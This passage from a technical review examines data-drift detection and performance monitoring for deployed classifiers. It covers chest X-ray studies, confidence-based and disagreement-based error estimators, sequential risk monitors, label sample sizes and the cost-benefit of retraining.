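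Timely labels would have revealed the damage. In a simulation, Lafrance and colleagues assumed 300 new people a day and an alarm when precision fell by more than five points. The first alarm came at step 6 with immediate labels and at step 10 with labels a week late. With labels a month late, no alarm came before the simulation ended.

They also weakened the links of four other influential columns by up to half, and precision never stayed below 0.7 for three steps in a row, so even real concept drift does not always do serious harm. The simulation shows that a model can lose much of its value while its inputs stay the same, but not how common this is. In a real workforce, people who turned away from professional help would probably answer some other questions differently too.

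### Drift without much harm in chest X-rays

In a hospital study, by contrast, the inputs changed but measured performance did not. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024), Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues used 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group between 2016 and 2020. Their classifier was built to detect 14 findings, such as pneumonia. To measure drift, they computed MMD on a combination of image embeddings and the classifier's outputs, comparing 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from a later one.

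When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, a previously uncommon pattern of lung damage quickly became common, and fewer patients came in with other diseases. MMD detected this shift after a delay, but the classifier's AUROC, averaged over the 14 findings, barely changed.

Kore and colleagues also created drift by adding more patients of one kind. The AUROC stayed fairly stable in most of these tests, but the amount of drift needed for an alarm varied widely. An extra 5% of patients aged 18 to 35 triggered an alarm, but it took an extra 30% of patients over 65. Detection also depended on the number of images. When they added more men, tests on 500 images never came close to an alarm, but tests on 4,000 images detected a 40% increase.

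They conclude that performance is a poor guide to whether the data have drifted, and recommend monitoring both. The same result means that a team deciding when to retrain would learn little about performance from drift alone. The result has limits, however. AUROC depends only on how the classifier ranks patients, so it can stay the same while the predicted probabilities become wrong. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, and averaging can hide changes in individual findings. For example, when the mix of hospital sites changed, the average measures moved by less than 3%, but the scores for some findings moved more. The labels also came from software that read the radiologists' reports, and drift could have affected that software too.

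Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, measured the link between drift scores and harm more directly. They tested two public chest X-ray classifiers on 2,000 images altered in 30 ways, using ten kinds of change, such as blur, noise and rotation, at three strengths each. Across the resulting 60 pairs of classifier and alteration, an MMD test raised an alarm in 97% when applied to the classifiers' embeddings and in 52% when applied to their outputs.

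Badea and colleagues also changed the embeddings in a way that could not affect the classifiers' outputs. A classifier's last layer computes each output as a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. If an output is h₁ − h₂, for example, adding 5 to both h₁ and h₂ changes the embedding but not the output. These classifiers have 1,024 numbers in each embedding and only 18 outputs, so the embedding can move in more than 1,000 independent directions without changing any output. They moved the embeddings along one such direction, by three different amounts in each of the two classifiers. The test on embeddings raised an alarm all six times, and the test on outputs never did. The altered images showed a weaker form of the same effect, since typically about 87% of the change in their embeddings was in directions that did not affect the five outputs under study.

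They tested whether the drift scores could predict harm, measured as the rise in the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true outcome. For each drift score, they fitted a simple formula to predict this rise, using nine kinds of alteration and one classifier, then tested it on the tenth kind with the other classifier. The best drift score was the distance that the average predicted probabilities had moved. Its predictions were off by 0.007 on average, compared with 0.015 for always guessing the average harm. The scores based on embeddings did no better than that guess.

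The ranking of drift scores changed when harm was defined as a fall in AUROC. MMD on embeddings then predicted harm best, and the probability score did worse than guessing the average. A team therefore has to decide which kind of error matters before choosing a drift score.

Badea and colleagues disclose that both classifiers also fell short of the quality they had required in advance. In a follow-up with two better classifiers, the embedding scores did beat the guess, but the probability score was still the best for the Brier score. Every alteration in the study kept the true labels, so none of these results cover concept drift.

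### Distance as a predictor of accuracy

Hinder and colleagues took eight artificial and three real datasets and created versions of them with only input drift, only concept drift or both. They trained eight kinds of model on data from before the drift and tested them on data from after it, 1,000 times each. Input drift alone reduced accuracy in every combination of model and dataset except two, where the result was unclear.

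The way they made the input drift probably explains much of this. They divided the space of inputs into regions and changed which regions the data came from, so the models had to predict in places where they had few or no training examples. Models tend to make more errors there, so input drift away from the training data tends to raise the error. A drift score measures this kind of drift only if its reference window resembles the training data. For example, if the reference window is last week's sale and the model was trained on a normal year, the end of the sale produces a high drift score even though the payments become more like the training data.

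Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, found an even closer link in images. They made many altered test sets by replacing each photo's background and applying three random changes, such as rotation or a colour shift. For each set, they measured the classifier's accuracy and the Fréchet distance between its embeddings and those of the training data. The rank correlation between accuracy and distance was about −0.91, where −1 would mean that accuracy always fell as distance rose. They then fitted a straight line to predict accuracy from distance and tested it on real datasets from other sources.

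| Test set | Predicted from the distance | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL (photos) | 83.9% | 86.1% |
| ImageNet (photos) | 83.2% | 88.8% |
| Caltech (photos) | 79.8% | 93.4% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 26.3% | 25.5% |
| USPS (handwritten digits) | 50.1% | 64.1% |

The predicted order was right for the two sets of digits but reversed for the three sets of photos. Caltech was furthest from the training data and had the highest accuracy. Its photos show one clear object on a plain background, which makes them unlike the cluttered training photos and also easier to classify. The correlation of −0.91 among artificial shifts therefore does not carry over reliably to real ones. But three datasets are too few to show that the link reverses in general, since chance alone would produce this order one time in six.

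*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) reports the same problem in a broader comparison of Fréchet distance, MMD and a score based on a domain classifier. Formulas fitted on artificial shifts did not reliably predict accuracy changes under natural shifts from any of these distances. The change in the model's average confidence was a better predictor, and several later methods for estimating error build on it.

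### When a drift score is informative

A drift score is more informative about errors if it covers features the model relies on. Scores on the model's outputs do this automatically, since changes the model ignores do not affect them. They can still miss new kinds of input, such as the slippers the model mistakes for shoes. For tabular data, scores on a few important columns are a reasonable alternative, although the survey simulation shows that drift in most of these columns may still be harmless.

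The relation between inputs and labels must also stay stable. This is plausible for the shop's product photos, because a picture of a shoe still shows a shoe whatever else changes. Liu and colleagues suggest that images and text usually contain most of what determines the label, while tables often leave out something important. A stable relation is much less plausible for fraud, because criminals keep changing their methods.

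A past link between drift scores and errors is only useful if the new drift is of a similar kind. Once the labels have arrived, the shop can check for such a link by comparing each week's drift score with that week's error. With 52 weeks of data, a correlation below about 0.27 could easily be chance, and the true limit is higher because neighbouring weeks resemble each other. The errors have to come from one model that stayed unchanged all year, since regular retraining would hide the damage from drift. Even a strong correlation may only reflect the yearly cycle of sales and holidays, and it would be of little use in predicting the model's errors during the first attack by a new gang.

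If these conditions are in doubt, a drift alarm can still help a team decide when to measure the error. Kore and colleagues suggest that hospitals where labels are expensive use an alarm as the signal to label new images and check whether the model has become worse. A random sample of 400 labelled examples can estimate an error rate near 10% to within about three percentage points. One person could label 400 of the shop's photos in an afternoon.

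## Detecting harmful shift without waiting for labels

A team considering retraining wants to know whether the model has become worse. Several methods estimate this before the true labels are available, and each assumes a relationship between the model's errors and its inputs or outputs.

### Estimating error from the model's confidence

Many classifiers output a probability for each class. If a fraud model gives a payment a 10% probability of fraud and classifies it as legitimate, that classification should have a 10% chance of being wrong. Averaging these chances over a window of predictions gives an estimate of the model's error rate without labels. NannyML's version is *confidence-based performance estimation* (CBPE).

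The estimate is right only if the model is *calibrated*, meaning it is correct on 90% of the payments where its confidence is 90%, and likewise at every other confidence level. In the earlier example, the model misclassifies 10% of payments from established customers (group A) and 30% from new ones (group B). A calibrated model would have 90% confidence on payments from A and 70% on those from B, while an overconfident one might have 95% and 85%.

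| Current window | True error | Estimate, calibrated model | Estimate, overconfident model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% A, 20% B | 14% | 14% | 7% |
| 50% A, 50% B | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 80% A, 20% B, new kind of fraud in A | 26% | 14% | 7% |

The calibrated model's estimate follows the growth of group B exactly, while the overconfident model's estimate shows only half the rise. Neither estimate changes with the new fraud, because those payments look the same as before and get the same probabilities. CBPE measures the input term of the change in error and assumes the conditional term is zero.

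*Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) states that confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) requires calibrated scores and no concept drift. It notes that ordinary training often produces uncalibrated scores, so a team may first have to correct them using labelled data. With concept drift, CBPE may understate the change in performance, and its estimates became less accurate in preliminary experiments on other real datasets.

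Calibration can also fail without concept drift. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to its predictions on two equally common kinds of payment, and is right on 95% of one kind and 85% of the other. It is calibrated on average. If only the second kind remains, the estimated error is still 10%, but the true error is 15%. *DAPPER* (2021), which estimates the accuracy of models that run on mobile sensor data, cites studies in which calibration became much worse under shift. In its own preliminary test of temperature scaling, a common correction, the uncorrected scores correlated best with accuracy on average.

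*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* calls this problem circular because the estimate is least reliable when a team most needs it. That seems right for fraud, but for a stable task, such as sorting product photos, CBPE is an easy way to notice that hard cases have become more common.

### Student-teacher and margin methods

STUDD (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021), one of the label-free detectors in the 2026 benchmark, looks for a change in how well a second model (the student) imitates the deployed model (the teacher). The teacher classifies its own training examples, and the student learns to reproduce those classifications instead of the true labels. Both models then classify each new example in the live stream. A disagreement counts as 1 and an agreement as 0, and a detector such as Page-Hinkley monitors these values as if they were the teacher's errors.

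STUDD relies on the hypothesis that drift disrupts the agreement between the student and the teacher. Because both models are fixed, their outputs for a given input never change, so the rate of disagreement can change only when the mix of inputs does. Suppose they disagree on 2% of payments in group A and 10% in group B. The overall rate is 3.6% when group A makes its usual 80% of payments, and 6% when each group makes half. STUDD can detect that increase, but not a new kind of fraud whose payments look like those already in group A.

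A rise in disagreement can also be harmless, because the student may imitate the teacher badly on unfamiliar payments that the teacher classifies correctly. Disagreement can also stay low when the teacher is wrong, as when the teacher mistakes slippers for shoes and the student has learned to do the same. Cerqueira and colleagues tested STUDD on 19 data streams and found it more conservative than other methods, which fits its low scores in the later benchmark.

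Sethi and Kantardzic's *margin density drift detection* (MD3) needs only the deployed model. Some classifiers, such as support vector machines, separate two classes with a boundary and have a *margin*, a strip on either side of the boundary where the classification is least certain. MD3 tracks the share of examples that fall in the margin. If that share is normally 8%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, a team might set the alarm at a change of three percentage points in either direction. For classifiers without a margin, MD3 can instead train several models on different subsets of the columns and count the examples on which they disagree.

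When MD3 raises an alarm, the team first requests labels and retrains only if they confirm that accuracy has fallen. This prevents needless retraining when more payments fall in the margin but the model still classifies them well. The label check doesn't help when MD3 misses a harmful shift. If a gang's fraudulent orders look like very ordinary purchases, they lie far from the boundary on the honest side, so the margin density hardly changes and nobody requests labels.

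### Disagreement tests

STUDD trains a student model to agree with the deployed model. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces Detectron, a test that searches for a second model that fits the old data equally well but disagrees with the deployed model on the new data. If such a model exists, the training data do not determine how to classify the new examples, so the deployed model's predictions on them are less trustworthy.

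The rival is the same kind of model as the deployed one and is trained on the same labelled examples, plus the unlabelled new ones. Its loss favours correct predictions on the labelled examples and any prediction other than the deployed model's on the new ones. Each new example has a weight of 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of new examples, so disagreeing on all of them counts for less than getting one more labelled example right. Further rivals are then trained to disagree on the new examples where no earlier rival has disagreed with the deployed model.

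Rival models can disagree even without drift, so Detectron repeats the search on unseen examples from the old distribution. If they can disagree on 12 of 20 new payments but only 4 of 20 old ones, that suggests a harmful shift. Ginsberg and colleagues report better detection than earlier methods on image and tabular data, particularly when there are few new examples, sometimes as few as ten.

Detectron assumes that P(Y|X) stays fixed and treats possible disagreement between models as a sign of actual error. The second assumption can cause false alarms. Suppose every shoe in the training photos appears next to its box. The deployed model may recognize shoes by their shape and another model by the box, and both do equally well on those photos. If sellers stop showing the boxes, the second model can disagree with the deployed one about the new photos, so Detectron may raise an alarm although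 the deployed model is still right. The supporting theorem proves that enough extra disagreement implies a shift in the inputs, but not that the error has risen.

Detectron can also miss harmful shift. If models of this type cannot separate slippers from shoes, a second model cannot label the slippers differently without also mislabelling shoes from the original data. Detectron then finds little disagreement, and the original model continues to mislabel slippers.

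Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, found a flaw in Detectron's search. Its loss rewards the rival for spreading probability over all the other classes, although choosing any one of them would be enough to disagree. With ten classes, suppose the reward for disagreeing about a certain kind of photo is five times the reward for agreeing. The rival should disagree, but the loss is lowest when the original class gets 1/6 of the probability and the other nine share 5/6, about 9% each. The original class still has the highest probability, so the rival agrees.

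Marchant and colleagues propose a loss without this flaw. In their experiments on estimating a model's error under shift, it produced more disagreement than the existing losses in almost 80% of cases. It also made the test for harmful shift more sensitive. However, finding more rivals does not remove the false alarms from those that disagree where the deployed model is right.

### A detector for tabular foundation models

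A *tabular foundation model* learns in advance from millions of artificial tables. Given a table of labelled examples and some new rows, it predicts the new rows' labels. Because the model isn't trained separately for each task, training rival models from scratch is impractical.

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) adapts the disagreement idea to these models. Its detector, CALD, keeps a small set of labelled old examples, called the *anchor*. CALD briefly adjusts the last part of the model, with the goals of predicting the anchor labels correctly and changing the model's earlier predictions on a new batch. These goals conflict when the batch resembles the old data, so the anchor error stays fairly high, but if the batch is very different, the model can meet both and the error falls. CALD raises an alarm when the anchor error is lower than in about 95% of trial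 runs on old data.

Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD on 14 datasets and counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 points. With the better of two foundation models for each dataset, CALD detected at least 99% of harmful batches in six of the seven harmful cases. It also raised no alarm at least 92% of the time in four of the seven benign cases. MMD almost always raised an alarm in five of the benign cases.

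CALD still raises some false alarms because it responds to shifts anywhere in the data, while the model's accuracy depends on how many examples fall where it makes mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues therefore added a confidence check, so that an alarm is raised only if CALD detects a shift and the model's confidence has also dropped. They tested this on 15 datasets with one foundation model and a fixed learning rate. The last row of the table averages their results for the confidence check alone.

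| Rule | Correct silence on benign shifts | Detection of harmful shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| CALD and the confidence check | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Confidence check alone | 0.76 | 0.97 |

The second check removed many false alarms with little downside. On a dataset of hospital readmissions, the share of benign shifts that correctly raised no alarm rose from 0 to 1. But the confidence check alone did better than CALD on both measures, and it is much simpler. Like CBPE, it would miss real harm if the model were overconfident. The check did not help on a bank's marketing data, where confidence fell sharply during a shift that counted as benign. Accuracy there had fallen by 4.4 points, just under the limit for a harmful shift, and many teams would want an alarm for a drop of that size.

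### Monitors that bound the error over time

None of these tests limits the number of false alarms when a team repeats them indefinitely. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, provide such a limit for a stream with labels. Their monitor works as follows:

1. The team chooses a loss with an upper limit, a tolerance for harmless increases, and the highest acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm, such as 5%.
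2. From labelled data set aside before deployment, the monitor computes an upper bound on the model's normal error.
3. After each new label, it computes a lower bound on the average error since monitoring began. The bounds are built to hold at every moment at once.
4. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

Suppose a model's error is 10% on 2,000 held-out payments. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, gives an upper bound of about 13% on the normal error with 97.5% confidence. With a tolerance of five points, the alarm goes off once the lower bound on the production error passes 18%. If the true production error is 25% from the start, a simple version of the lower bound needs about 1,900 labels to pass that threshold. The bounds that Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend adapt to the variance of the losses and can be faster.

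The guarantee holds for any kind of shift, including concept drift, even when labels arrive late or cover only some of the examples. But late labels delay the alarm, and if only the payments the model approved get labels, its error on the rest remains unknown.

The monitor is also slow when harm begins late, because it averages over the whole period. If the error is 10% for the first 10,000 examples and then jumps to 25%, the average passes 18% only after another 11,400 examples. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at each moment. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops a related method whose expected detection delay shrinks as the rise in error grows.

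Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, avoid the need for new labels by training a second model, the *error estimator*, to predict the size of the deployed model's error from an example's inputs. Its predictions are often poor, so they use them only to separate high errors from low ones. They flag examples whose predicted error is above a cut-off, which they choose on labelled old data to catch as many high errors as possible while keeping false flags below a limit, such as 20% of all flags. The monitor then tracks the share of live examples flagged, subtracts the usual share of false flags, and compares bounds as before.

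The method assumes that false flags do not become more common in the live stream. Suppose the estimator normally flags 10% of payments: 8% are real errors and 2% are false flags. A campaign then brings in many honest new customers who resemble risky ones, and the flagged share doubles to 20%. If the model classifies all the extra payments correctly, the true error rate is still 8%, but the monitor estimates 18% and raises a false alarm. If concept drift instead causes new errors on payments that the estimator does not flag, the monitor misses them.

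Amoukou and colleagues simulated thousands of shifts in four tabular datasets by removing part of a group from the training data and gradually adding it back to the stream. Their monitor found 83% of the shifts that the same test would have detected with true labels, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the estimated errors instead found 67% of those shifts, and 41% of the alarms were false. These shifts suit the method well because the removal affected only the training data, so the error estimator could still learn from labelled examples of the group that later grew.

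Natural shifts were harder to detect. They trained a model on each US state's 2014 census data and tested it on data from the other states and Puerto Rico from 2014 to 2018. Their monitor found 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. Any rise in error, however small, counted as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have mattered little. Still, a team that took the absence of an alarm as proof that its model's error had not risen would often have been wrong.

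### Adding a few true labels

A small number of true labels can correct a label-free estimate. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses another model to label most of the data and the true labels to measure that model's error.

For example, suppose a language model labels 15,000 customer messages, and the deployed model's error against these labels is 12%. People then label 1,000 further messages. On these, the error is 11% by the language model's labels and 16% by the true ones, so the language model's labels understate the error by five points. The corrected estimate is 12 + 5 = 17%. This estimate is right on average even if the language model's labels are bad, provided that the human-labelled messages are a random sample. Better labels from the language model make the estimate more precise,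 and the monitor can give them less weight if they are poor.

In the experiments, each time step had one true label and 15 unlabelled examples. The table shows when the true average error passed the tolerated level and when each monitor raised its alarm.

| Task | Limit passed | Labels only | True and machine-made labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with increasing noise | step 600 | about step 800 | about step 760 |
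| Language model with harder questions | step 280 | about step 530 | about step 500 |

In the image experiment, a monitor without true labels never raised an alarm. Adding machine-made labels helped, but shortened a delay of 200 or more steps by only 30 to 40. A better labelling model reduced the delay further. On the language task, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest labeller and step 450 with the strongest. In most experiments, Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a stricter limit would make every monitor slower.

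### What unlabelled data cannot show

All the label-free methods fail on the same case, in which the inputs stay as they were and only P(Y|X) changes. Compare a harmless world, where nothing has changed, with a harmful one, where the inputs have the same distribution p but the labels depend on them differently. For independent examples, the proof takes two lines:

In both worlds, P(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · … · p(xₙ).

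So for any alarm rule that uses only x₁, …, xₙ, P(alarm in the harmful world) = P(alarm in the harmless world).

Using the deployed model, its confidence, a student model or a rival model does not help the rule distinguish the two worlds, because these all depend only on the inputs and old data, which are the same in both. A rule with a 5% false alarm rate therefore detects this kind of harm 5% of the time, however severe it is and however much unlabelled data the rule has.

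Nguyen and colleagues confirmed this by swapping the classes' labels in ten datasets while leaving the inputs alone. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 points. On nine of the datasets, CALD's AUROC for distinguishing the changed batches from normal ones stayed within 0.03 of its level without any shift. In the tenth, the procedure had also slightly changed the inputs. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* reports the same pattern for about 590,000 card transactions, with simulated label delays of 30 to 180 days. A combination of label-free signals detected input drift every time, whether or not concept drift accompanied it, but missed concept drift that left the inputs unchanged.

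Real concept drift often changes the inputs too, so a label-free monitor may still catch it, but fraudsters have every reason to prevent this.

### How many labels a check needs

The practical answer is to label a small random sample of recent examples. Suppose the model's normal error p₀ is well known from a large test set, and the team wants to notice a rise to p₁. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, the sample size is approximately

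n = [ (1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

where z is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the rise and 1.28 for a 90% chance. The table applies this to a rise of five percentage points.

| Normal error | Error after the rise | Labels for an 80% chance | Labels for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7% | about 80 | about 125 |
| 10% | 15% | about 250 | about 360 |
| 30% | 35% | about 535 | about 745 |

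So about 250 labels are enough for a model that normally has a 10% error rate. Detecting a smaller rise takes far more labels, about 5,700 for a rise from 10% to 11%. Repeated checks also need larger samples. If a team checks every week and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm in a year, the Bonferroni correction raises the requirement from 250 to about 610 labels a week.

Random samples are less useful when one class is rare. If 3% of payments are fraudulent, a sample of 250 contains only seven or eight frauds. Detecting that the model now misses 40% of frauds instead of 20% takes about 30 frauds, which means labelling about 1,000 random payments. Labelling only payments with high risk scores would require fewer labels, but it would leave out the frauds that the model mistakes for legitimate payments.

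In *Time to Retrain?*, Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024) try to detect drift with fewer labels. Their method, CDSeer, groups recent examples into clusters, and experts label a few from each, at most about 1% of the data. CDSeer spreads these labels to similar examples and uses them to train a second model, the inspector. A detector such as DDM then monitors how often the inspector and the deployed model disagree. Unlike STUDD's student, the inspector learns from new labels, so it can reveal concept drift even when the distribution of inputs stays the same.

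On a private dataset at the telecoms company Ericsson, CDSeer used 99% fewer labels than the previous best method of this kind, and its precision was 57.1% higher. Using so few labels works only if similar examples have the same label. If a few stolen-card orders fall in a large cluster of legitimate ones, the experts will probably label only legitimate orders, and CDSeer will give the fraudulent ones the same label. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the error without any assumption about clusters.

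For some tasks, such as predicting whether a borrower will repay, no one can provide the labels early. A lender can check whether it is getting more applicants of the kinds its model handles badly. But if applicants similar to past ones have become less likely to repay, the lender will not know until they start to miss payments.

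## What retraining gains and when it is worth its cost

Labels can confirm that a deployed model makes more errors than it used to. The argument for retraining also assumes that more errors mean retraining would help (the third premise) and that the help would be worth the cost (the fourth). Both premises depend on the error of the retrained model, which neither a drift score nor an error monitor can measure because that model does not exist yet.

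### Degradation and retraining gain

Degradation is the change in the deployed model's error between two times, while retraining gain is the difference in error between the old model and the retrained one on the same later data.

The shop's fraud model from the earlier example misclassifies 10% of payments from established customers and 30% of those from new ones. The table shows three things that could happen to the model.

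| Situation | Error before | Old model now | Retrained model | Degradation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New customers grow from 20% to 50% of payments | 14% | 20% | 20% | 6 points | 0 |
| New kind of fraud among established customers | 14% | 26% | 15.6% | 12 points | 10.4 points |
| No drift, but many more labelled payments from new customers | 14% | 14% | 12% | 0 | 2 points |

When new customers become more common, the error rises because their short histories make their payments harder to judge. A retrained model with the same columns has no more information about each customer than the old one. The model can learn the new kind of fraud, however, and retraining cuts the error among established customers from 25% to 12% in this example. In the last row nothing has gone wrong, but the first model had few new customers to learn from, and a year of extra labels lowers the error on them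 from 30% to 20%.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* makes the same point about its own check for degradation, which "measures loss, not the gain a new model would deliver". The loss equals the gain only if retraining restores exactly the old accuracy.

### A fraud detector that retraining barely helped

*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* reports a real case in which drift was large, performance clearly degraded, and retraining helped only a little. The model was an Isolation Forest, which detects unusual transactions without using fraud labels. The static version was trained on the first 60% of about 590,000 card transactions and scored the rest in four consecutive windows. Its F1 fell from 0.27 in the first window to 0.20 in the last, where KS tests flagged 65% of the 376 features.

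Four more models were each trained on one of the later windows. In the last window, the best of them was the one trained on the window before it, with an F1 of 0.22. Retraining therefore recovered 0.02 of the 0.07 that the static model had lost. The retrained models also declined as they aged. The best retrained model in the first window scored 0.30, but it was trained on later transactions, which no team could have had at the time.

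Most of the loss in F1 seems to come from fraud becoming harder to tell apart from ordinary spending, which a newer model of the same kind can do little about. The share of fraud also fell from 4.32% to 3.75%, which lowers F1 slightly even if the detector works as before. If precision and recall were both 0.27 at first, the lower fraud rate alone would lower F1 to about 0.255.

A random forest trained with fraud labels from the same early period showed no significant fall in AUROC in any window. F1 and AUROC measure different things, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that switching to a model that uses labels would have helped more than retraining the detectors, which don't. The retrained detectors had only a sixth as much training data as the static one, so retraining with more data might have helped more.

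### Text models that improved without retraining

The opposite is common in text. Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, trained models on data from one period and tested them on every later one. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for models built on the language model RoBERTa. The old model was trained on the earliest period and the retrained one on the period just before the last. The reviews and news articles each span 18 years, and the tweets span six.

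| Task | Old model, first test period | Old model, last period | Retrained model, last period | Fall in F1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of product reviews | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 | −4.0 | 5.0 |
| Section of a news article | 84.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| Restoring capital letters | 97.5 | 94.4 | 95.6 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| Finding names in tweets | 67.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 | −10.3 | 2.2 |

The sentiment model's accuracy improved over time, so an accuracy monitor would never have raised an alarm, yet retraining added five points. The model that restores capital letters did get worse, but it had the least to gain from retraining. Within each task the training sets were the same size, so the gains come from newer data.

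Degradation is a poor guide to when to retrain, partly because test periods differ in difficulty. The name-finding model trained on tweets from 2014 scored 67.8 on tweets from 2018 and 77.8 on tweets from 2019. The model had not changed, so the 2019 tweets were presumably easier. Retraining gain avoids this problem because it compares the old and retrained models on the same test data.

Switching to a different model can also improve scores more than training on newer data. An older name-finding model built on GloVe word vectors scored 54.1 on the 2019 tweets when trained on 2014 tweets, and 63.0 when trained on 2018 tweets. A RoBERTa model trained on the 2014 tweets scored 77.8. Some of the difference may come from RoBERTa's pretraining, which included text written after 2014.

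### Putting a price on the gain

Suppose a model makes a million predictions before its next planned replacement. Each error costs $0.10 and retraining now costs $2,000. With g for the gain, N for the number of predictions, c for the cost of an error and K for the cost of retraining, retraining pays if

g · N · c > K

The break-even gain is K / (N · c) = 2,000 / 100,000, or two percentage points.

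| Drift alarm | Gain | Value of the gain | After paying for retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.5 points | $500 | −$1,500 |
| yes | 11 points | $11,000 | +$9,000 |
| no | 3 points | $3,000 | +$1,000 |

A team that meets all three cases and retrains at every alarm nets $7,500. One that retrains every time nets $8,500, and one that knew the gains in advance would net $10,000. The alarms are useful in this example because they catch the case that matters most, but always retraining works slightly better. If retraining costs $4,000, following the alarms works better, netting $3,500 against $2,500 for always retraining.

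Drift scores can therefore be worth acting on if they tend to be high when the gain from retraining is large. How closely they track that gain varies between data streams. In *Entropy-Triggered Retraining as Nonequilibrium Entropy Production in Deployed Machine Learning Systems* (Shikhman, 2026), a trigger based on input drift performed nearly as well as retraining at every step in three domains, but far worse on heart recordings.

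### Labels, delay and the choice of training data

The $2,000 may leave out the largest cost, which is labelling. If the team also has to buy 3,000 new labels at $0.50 each, the total is $3,500 and the break-even gain rises to 3.5 points, so the three-point gain no longer covers the cost. *Self-labelling*, which uses a model's own predictions on new data as training labels, can reduce this expense. Agarwal and Nenkova found that it helped consistently, and that it worked better than new human labels for recognizing names in tweets. But they chose tasks in which the right answer does not depend on the date. If a fraud model labels a new kind of fraud as honest, a model trained on those labels would learn the same mistake.

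A retrained model is worth nothing until it goes live. If 200,000 of the million predictions are made before then, the 11-point gain is worth $8,800 and the three-point gain $2,400. The new model's advantage also declines over time. If it shrinks steadily from 11 points to zero over the full million predictions, it averages 5.5 points, and the gain is worth half as much as if the advantage had stayed at 11 points throughout.

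With the default settings in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, the full cycle of retraining and testing a new model takes about 6,390 examples. Labels arrive 800 examples late, and the framework waits for 1,890 labelled examples from after the drift, so it can retrain about 2,690 examples after the drift at the earliest. A trial on a fifth of the traffic then takes another 2,300 examples, and a trial on all of it takes 1,400, because each trial has to wait for labels again. On one artificial stream, the drift reversed every 2,253 examples, so the data had changed back before a new model could finish its trials.

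The team also has to choose how much old data to include. Recent data match current conditions but are scarce, and an estimate from few examples is noisy. Suppose a lender wants to estimate the default rate of a group of borrowers and has 400 recent cases and 10,000 old ones. If the true rate is now 10%, an estimate from the recent cases alone is typically off by 1.5 percentage points. If the old rate was 9%, pooling the two sets gives an error of about one point, so the old data help. If the old rate was 8%, the error is about 1.9 points, and the lender should drop the old data. In this example, pooling stops helping once the rate has moved by about 1.5 points.

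The same trade-off appears in experiments with whole models. When *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* lengthened the training window from 2,700 to 4,000 examples, one group of four streams gained an average of about 3,100 correct predictions per run, after deductions for the actions taken. Two streams of insect-sensor data lost about 43,500, probably because the longer window mixed data from before and after a change. Older data are also useful when drift recurs, because they contain the patterns that will return.

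### Cost-aware retraining

Žliobaite, Budka and Stahl (2015), in *Towards cost-sensitive adaptation*, treated a model update as an investment that a team should make only if it expects a return. They used past data to analyse this return, and later work turned the idea into rules for deciding whether to update as new data arrives.

One is CARA, from Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*. It distinguishes the labelled data that arrive from the unlabelled *queries* that users want answered. Their example is a firm that predicts house prices and whose customers only ask about mansions. If the prices of studio flats change, the labelled data drift and the model's error on them rises, but retraining would do little for the customers. CARA works as follows:

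1. For each query, it multiplies the old model's error on every recent labelled example by the example's similarity to the query, and averages the results over all the examples.
2. It computes the same average on the examples that the model trained on, and subtracts it.
3. It adds up these differences over all current queries. The sum is the *staleness cost*.
4. It retrains if the staleness cost exceeds a threshold. It chooses the threshold on past data, to minimize the total of staleness and retraining costs.

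The subtraction is meant to separate stale models from hard cases. If new customers become more common among the shop's queries while the labelled data stay the same, the two averages should be about equal, so CARA keeps the model. The new fraud, however, raises the error near established customers' payments from 10% to 25%, which CARA counts as staleness.

This may work less well in practice because the averages cover all examples, so they also grow when more examples resemble the query. Suppose new customers go from 20% to 50% of the labelled payments too, and only payments from the same group count as similar. The average for a new customer's payment rises from 0.2 × 30% = 6% to 0.5 × 30% = 15%, while the average for an established customer's payment falls only from 8% to 5%. If half of the queries come from each group, the staleness cost rises even though retraining would gain nothing.

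Mahadevan and Mathioudakis mainly used random forests, which usually make almost no errors on their own training data. Subtracting those errors therefore changes very little, and harder queries can still make the model look stale. CARA also can't detect a gain that comes only from more data.

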